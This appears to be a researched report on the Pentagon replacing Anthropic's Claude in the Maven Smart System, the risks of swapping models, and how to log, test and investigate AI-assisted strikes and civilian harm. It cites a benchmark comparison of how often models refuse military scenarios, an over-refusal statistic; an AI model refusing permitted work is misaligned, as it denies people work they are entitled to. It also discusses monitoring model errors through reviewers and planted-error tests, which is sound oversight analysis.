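OpenAI announced a deal for the military's classified networks within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, then hastily added limits on surveillance after protests from the public and its own staff. In an internal memo, Amodei, whose company OpenAI had just replaced, dismissed the deal's safety measures as "safety theater".

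Elon Musk's xAI had reached an agreement for classified systems that week. *Anthropic Remains Lone Holdout As Pentagon Signs Up Seven AI Firms* reports that Google also signed a deal for classified work, according to a source who spoke to Reuters. Live in the Future lists eight suppliers rather than seven: Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection AI, Oracle and SpaceX, another of Musk's companies. Some of these mainly supply chips or computing rather than language models.

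The limits in the Google and SpaceX agreements are less clear than those in OpenAI's. Hegseth's January order implies that no supplier may forbid a lawful use, so any stated limit needs careful reading. For instance, a clause against "unlawful surveillance" would still permit buying location records, a practice that worries Amodei. A legislator should ask to see the contract itself and ask who decides what an ambiguous limit means.

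By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that early versions tuned for military use were already in service. By 5 October the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and the use of OpenAI's tools had grown, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), which summarises a BBC report in Korean.

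None of this establishes which model now runs in the Maven Smart System. Claude is the only language model that public reporting has confirmed there. OpenAI, Google and xAI are the most likely to supply its replacement, and Palantir's software could use different models for different tasks. An inspector would need a list of the models used for each function and the date of each change.

### When the screen stays the same

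When the model changes, an officer may still see the same map, buttons and text box, because those are part of Palantir's software, but the answers can differ.

Developers usually adjust an assistant's instructions until one particular model behaves well, but another model may interpret the same instructions differently. If the instruction is to list only relevant reports, the old model might include an uncertain report about a food charity at the warehouse, while the new one leaves it out. One model might also search for only one spelling of a town's name where another would try three. If it missed reports as a result, the officer would read only that there were no further reports.

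Replacing a model can also change how often requests are refused. In the WARBENCH test of legal compliance, GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as many military scenarios as Claude Opus 4.6. The military versions may differ, but if the gap carried over to them, the Pentagon could have ended up with a model that refuses more often, even though it was looking for a less restrictive supplier.

A better model can also make new mistakes. Suppose the old model gets 20 of 1,000 target folders seriously wrong, and the new one gets only 10 seriously wrong, all of which the old model got right. The total has halved, but reviewers face 10 errors they haven't seen before. An analyst who has learned that the old model often confused similar place names may keep checking for that and not notice that the new model often leaves out dates.

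Replacing the model may also leave some of its work in place. Circlo reports second-hand that Palantir used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build the Maven Smart System and now has to rebuild parts of it. In the same account, some staff went back to sorting large datasets by hand in Excel. If this is right, the switch changed ordinary software as well as the model's answers, and both need testing.

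Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026) reported that estimate in March. The Pentagon finished replacing Claude in about seven months. The users may have been too pessimistic, or the Pentagon may have accepted less testing and fewer functions to meet its deadline. Error rates from before and after the change would help show which, but they are not public.

### What a buyer should require

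A buyer should first require a contract that states the exact model version and forbids anyone to replace it without the armed force's approval. Keeping the version fixed is fairly easy on classified networks, because a deployed model doesn't change by itself. Engineers can check the model file by computing a short digital fingerprint, which changes if the file does, and comparing it with the approved file's fingerprint. The approval should also cover the model's instructions, tools and settings.

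One difficulty with this, which the appeals court pointed out, is that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". Freezing a model for years would leave staff with an obsolete one. But a buyer can fix the version between approvals and still approve new versions often. The same rule should apply to upgrades from the existing supplier, because Anthropic upgrades Claude by training a new model to replace the old one, rather than patching it like ordinary software.

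Before each switch, testers should run the same folders through both models. They should report how many errors the new model fixed and how many it introduced, along with each model's total. Reviewers also need to take part, because the change may affect what they notice. Testers need to make the comparison, or at least save the old model's answers, before that model leaves the network. If nobody did either before October, the Pentagon may no longer be able to compare Claude properly with its replacement.

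The third requirement is that the force can restore the old model within hours if the new one starts to mislead reviewers. To do this, it needs to keep the old model's file, the computers to run it and the legal right to use it. The Pentagon gave up this option for Claude when it excluded Anthropic. Amodei had offered to keep Claude available during a transition for as long as necessary, but the offer is of little use while the ban lasts. A force that can't restore its old model needs a second approved model from another supplier, and staff who still practise working without any language model.

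### Who answers for the combination

The companies say publicly that the armed force is responsible for operations. Polly Scully says Palantir leaves each military to decide how far to automate targeting. Amodei accepts that the Pentagon, not a private company, makes military decisions. They are right about the decision to strike, since neither company approves targets.

These statements don't cover faults that arise when the parts work together. Suppose that after a change of model, summaries of old reports stop including dates, and an officer approves a strike on the warehouse because the intelligence looks recent. The developer can argue that its model followed its instructions, Palantir that the same instructions worked with the previous model, and the officer that nobody mentioned a change and the screen looked the same as the day before.

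A contract could assign most of these duties in advance. The integrator is best placed to test the model with its instructions and tools, because it knows them. An independent military tester should check the results. The developer should disclose known failures and any change in behaviour between versions. The command should tell every user when the model changes and explain what to watch for.

Someone also has to report failures to the developer. Anthropic could see neither the requests nor the answers, so it depended on military feedback. It told the court that the feedback on Claude's performance had been entirely positive apart from the argument over restrictions. The model may have worked well, or nobody may have linked a bad outcome to it, or secrecy rules may have kept reports of failures from leaving the network. Staff with security clearances could write invented cases that reproduce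 the same kind of mistake without real names or places, and send those to the developer.

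## Monitoring strikes and investigating civilian harm

A command can report a model's failure to the developer only if someone has traced a bad strike back to the model. If a strike on the hypothetical warehouse kills the staff of a food charity, investigators can probably find the launch record and the approved target list, but neither will show why the officer believed the warehouse held missile parts.

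### The records an investigator needs

Investigators have to reconstruct what the officer saw on the day of the strike. Software can save nearly all of that information automatically if someone decides beforehand to keep it.

| Record | What it could show about the warehouse |
|---|---|
| The data shown | Whether the search returned the report on the food charity, and whether the officer opened it |
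| Model version and instructions | Whether the model had recently changed, and whether testers had covered this version |
| Question and answer | Whether the officer asked only for supporting evidence, and whether the model left out a date |
| Reviewer's changes | Whether an analyst corrected the summary, and whether someone later undid the correction |
| Time taken | Whether the review lasted 20 seconds or 20 minutes |
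| Approval | Who consented, and which version of the target folder they had in front of them |

The data shown is the easiest of these to lose. Someone will probably correct the database entry after the strike, so a log that holds only a link to the entry will lead the investigator to the corrected version. The log has to hold a copy of the entry as it was when shown. The investigator also can't rely on asking the model the same question again, because a new version, or even the same one, may answer differently.

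An investigator may not be able to identify the cause of an error from a partial log. Suppose the log contains the model's summary, which doesn't mention the charity, but not the list of documents that the search returned. The investigator can't tell whether the search missed the report or the model left it out. A search failure calls for a better search tool, while an omission by the model calls for different instructions or another model.

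All these records also need to share one identifying number for each target, from nomination to damage assessment. Storage is not an obstacle, since at a megabyte of text per target, the records for all 13,000 targets struck in Iran would take up about 13 gigabytes, though images would need much more.

### What is known about Maven's records

The Pentagon has not published what the Maven Smart System logs or how long it keeps the logs. The software follows a target from detection to strike, so it presumably saves some history. The best evidence of how usable that history is comes from the strike in Iraq on the night of 2–3 February 2024, before the system had a language model. Central Command couldn't match that strike to its list of AI-assisted strikes.

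That night, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said Maven's computer vision had helped identify targets. She stressed that staff used it to find potential targets, not to verify them (The National, 2024). One strike hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent his family a letter of condolence.

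Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a spokesperson for the command first told reporters there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then added that the command had "no way of knowing". Both statements can be true if nobody recorded the software's role in each strike, but then the lack of any indication is very weak evidence that AI wasn't used. A record may also exist somewhere that the spokesperson's office couldn't search. In either case, an investigator would be unable to establish whether AI was used.

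Military investigators don't seem to have been examining the technology behind the choice of target. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's civilian-harm assessments and found none that did. In 2021 the Pentagon's inspector general raised a broader concern, finding that Central Command's reviews of civilian casualties might contain errors and omissions.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency uses AI so routinely that it has written a standard disclosure to attach to AI-generated intelligence products. If the disclosure stayed with a product when an analyst pasted it into a target folder, a later investigator could at least see which intelligence was AI-generated and start there. It isn't publicly known whether the disclosure stays attached.

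### Why a low rejection rate is ambiguous

Good logs would also let a command count how often reviewers reject the software's recommendations. A low rejection rate could mean that the recommendations are good or that the reviewers are inattentive. Suppose reviewers reject 20 of 1,000 recommendations. They may have caught every error if only 20 were wrong, but if 100 were wrong, they approved at least 80 wrong targets.

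The rejection rate *r* depends on three unknowns: the share of recommendations that are wrong (*e*), the share of wrong ones that reviewers catch (*c*) and the share of correct ones that they reject (*f*).

*r* = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Testers can get only *r* from the log. To find *c* and *f*, they can mix unmarked test folders, some with known errors and some known to be sound, into the reviewers' ordinary work. Airport software similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. A planted folder must never be able to reach a pilot, so testers should use a separate copy of the system or a block that no user can lift.

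If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, the estimate of *c* is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 81%. That is enough to rule out a catch rate near zero or near 100%, but not to distinguish a team that catches 60% of errors from one that catches 80%. If they caught 350 of 500, the interval would narrow to about 66% to 74%.

Rearranging the formula gives the share of real recommendations that are wrong:

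*e* = (*r* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

Suppose reviewers reject 3% of 1,000 real recommendations, and in tests with planted folders they catch 70% of errors and wrongly reject 1% of sound targets. Then *e* is 0.02 / 0.69, or about 2.9%. About 29 of the recommendations were wrong, of which reviewers caught 20 and approved nine. Given the interval for *c* alone, the number approved could be anywhere from five to 16. If *f*, the share of sound targets wrongly rejected, is 2% instead of 1%, the estimate falls from nine to about four, so testers need hundreds of sound folders as well as the faulty ones.

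The method assumes that planted errors are as hard to notice as real ones. A wrong date is easier to spot than a missing report, so testers should give the catch rate for each kind of error separately. Reviewers who know that some folders are planted will probably be more careful, which is a benefit, but the measured rate then holds only while the checks continue. Repeating the exercise every few months would reveal automation bias as it develops, because the catch rate would fall even if the rejection rate in the log hardly changed.

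### US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

No such figures are public for Maven, so researchers have to look for its effects in casualty records. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) used Airwars' data to compare US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after December 2017. Katrina Manson reported that Maven arrived that month at Baledogle, an air base where US special forces were stationed. This early version used computer vision and had no language model.

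Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the counts, which cover strikes that Airwars attributes to US forces, whether or not the military declared them.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

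Deaths more than tripled, but most of the increase reflects a larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. So roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect more strikes, and the other 19 reflect more deaths per strike.

The faster pace counts against Maven only if Maven helped cause it. Maven may have contributed, since the programme's aims included finding more targets and speeding up strikes, but the timing is only weak evidence that it did. U.S. Africa Command (2019) counted 35 strikes in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 28 in the first months of 2019. The official count rose by only a third in 2018, Maven's first full year, and accelerated later. Staff may have needed a year to learn to use the software, but other causes would explain the pattern equally well.

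Looser rules for strikes are the strongest alternative explanation. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration relaxed this standard and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also came to rely more on private contractors. These changes could have increased the number of strikes and the deaths per strike even without the software. Since they came before December 2017, the "before" period includes some months under the looser rules. A better comparison would put those months in a separate group, though that group would contain few strikes.

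The difference could also be due to chance. One in seven strikes before Maven is about nine strikes, and one in five afterwards is about 31. Even if the underlying risk had stayed the same, a gap that large would appear about one time in four. Some of the difference may also come from a change in who collected the data. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally collected much of the information on strikes before 2019.

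The study therefore doesn't show that Maven caused more civilian deaths, and Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed. He concludes more narrowly that there is no evidence of a benefit, which is fair, but those other factors could also have masked one. If the looser rules caused many more civilian deaths, Maven might have prevented some of them and the totals would still be about the same.

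A Palantir spokesperson replied that Maven's technology was critical to deterrence and "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The reply doesn't address the Somali figures, some of which date from before Palantir took over from Google. The article includes no response from the Pentagon. Official casualty records would not have settled the matter. The Intercept (2020) reported that, by February 2020, Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia.

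### Cuts to the staff who investigate harm

Investigators also do work that logs cannot replace, including interviewing survivors and judging whether a local witness is reliable. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to build up its capacity for this work, with 133 actions under 11 objectives. It later opened a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, but most of that capacity is now gone.

The centre had about 40 staff in January 2025 and nine by the end of September, according to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026). The department calls this a reduction of about two-thirds, but its figures imply more than three-quarters. Admiral Cooper, who leads Central Command, said its civilian-harm team went from ten people to one, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*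 (2026). Two defence officials also told The Intercept that the centre's remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as the Minab strike.

The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that the Pentagon had not fully met any of the 11 objectives by September 2025, when the plan was supposed to be complete. The Army had stopped paying for a database of civilian-harm incidents that was due to enter service that October, and for instructors who trained "red teams" to challenge mistaken identifications. The inspector general concluded that the Pentagon might not be complying with the civilian-harm policy that federal law requires it to have. The cuts were only part of the cause. The committee in charge took until December 2024 to decide which office was responsible for each action, and relied on offices to report their own progress.

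The Pentagon attributes the cuts to a department-wide "realignment of priorities and resources". *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) links them to Defense Secretary Hegseth's emphasis on "lethality". The under secretary for policy told the inspector general that the centre still had full-time staff and so met its legal requirement. He also said that policy should reflect the current leadership's priorities, and he saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance.

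Military officials told the inspector general that misidentifying a target wastes munitions, which should matter even to a defence secretary concerned only with lethality. *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that all the top commanders Hegseth polled in 2025 wanted to keep the civilian protection programme intact. By August 2026 the Pentagon was considering restoring part of it.

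The cuts left very few people to investigate civilian harm in a large war. In May 2026 Cooper said he knew of one active civilian-casualty investigation from strikes that used 13,629 munitions, and that the military had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The Intercept notes that Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents in Iran. If there were 300 and each took a week to assess, one person would need about six years.

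### The AI assistant

While it was losing staff, the centre developed an AI assistant. Staff loaded the centre's guidance into AskSage, the Army's general AI platform, and tested a connection to the Maven Smart System. In a Scarlet Dragon exercise, the assistant cut by 97% the time civil affairs staff needed to validate information about the civilian environment. The Pentagon says this frees staff for other work. Three Army corps have asked for access.

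The Department of War describes the assistant as a prototype that helps staff analyse information about civilians during operations, presumably including where they live and which buildings they use. That work helps to prevent harm but doesn't investigate who died in a strike and why, so press accounts that describe it as AI doing civilian-harm assessments are misleading. The centre also added a layer of civilian data to the Maven Smart System's map. A defence official who was otherwise scathing about the cuts told The Intercept that this data gave civilians a "better layer of protection".

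A 97% saving would cut a ten-hour job to 18 minutes. The department doesn't report whether the validated information was correct, so the result has the same weakness as other speed claims from Scarlet Dragon. The centre itself found that military exercises generally lack realistic civilians, so they are a poor place to test such a tool.

AI could eventually help with real assessments too. A study the centre commissioned from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation, recommended using it to analyse data in wars too large for investigators to examine every incident. An assistant could, for instance, match hundreds of local reports to strike times and places, though people would still have to interview the witnesses.

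### What outsiders can establish

Outside investigators are often good at finding out what happened on the ground. In August 2026 the Pentagon accepted that it had killed 80 people in strikes on a Yemeni port in April 2025 and 68 at a detention centre. Airwars had referred both cases and put the minimum death toll at the port at 84, according to its article *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026).

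The two sides agree much less about the total. These cases and a third strike in Yemen, which killed five, account for all 153 civilian deaths that the Pentagon acknowledged for 2025 (CBS News, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*, 2026). Airwars counted at least 224 in Yemen alone, in at least 30 incidents. Part of the gap may arise because the Department of War (2026) includes a case only if it judges civilian casualties "more likely than not". An understaffed office will reach that judgment in fewer cases, so a low official count may partly reflect limited investigation.

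Outsiders can rarely establish why a strike went wrong. They can name the dead in Minab, but while the inquiry is unpublished they can't tell which warnings officers saw or whether a language model wrote any of the target folder. Senators asked Hegseth whether AI had helped to select the target, and Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) found no confirmation either way. The Next Web (2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which develops Claude, maintained that the principle of human decision-making had been "obeyed" in Minab but said he didn't know what role Claude had played. Knowing that a person approved the strike would not tell him whether that person had relied on Claude.

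Details of how a strike happened occasionally emerge years later. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's role became public only in 2026, through Manson's book. Maven correctly detected the vehicle, but if the survivor's account is true, the fatal mistake was to treat the men in it as fighters, and only the unpublished review could show how that happened.

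A detailed disclosure lets readers judge the reasoning behind a strike. In a short summary of one inquiry, the Department of War admits that US forces mistook a civilian, Lutfi Hasan Masto, for an al-Qaeda target, but it withholds many of the facts as classified and doesn't explain the error. Airwars reports that a strike in May 2017 killed two people, both children. The military declassified a fuller file on that strike more than three years later, and it shows that staff had chosen a vehicle on weak grounds, the speed it was travelling.

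The US Department of Defense has recently been disclosing less about civilian harm. DeCamp (2026) notes in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* that Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and civilian-harm assessments in 2025. The table of contents of the department's Inspector General report *Operation Epic Fury* (2026), the first such report to Congress on the Iran war, lists sections on costs, munitions and American losses but none on civilian harm.

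The military can fairly keep some details secret, because an enemy who learns what the software looks for can hide from it or imitate a hospital. But for each confirmed case of harm, it could publish whether AI contributed and what kind, how old the intelligence was, whether anyone had raised a doubt, and whether the cause was a wrong record, a wrong summary or a rushed review, all without revealing what the software looks for. Inspectors with clearance could check these answers against the logs. The military could also publish rejection rates and the results of planted-error tests in aggregate, after a delay.

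Recording whether each strike was AI-assisted would allow a much better study than the Somali one, because researchers could compare similar strikes made in the same months under the same rules. They would need about 600 AI-assisted strikes and 600 others to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between harm in 14% of strikes and harm in 20%. Somalia had only 217 strikes in four years. The war in Iran had more than enough, provided that somebody recorded which strikes were AI-assisted and that enough strikes were made without AI for comparison.
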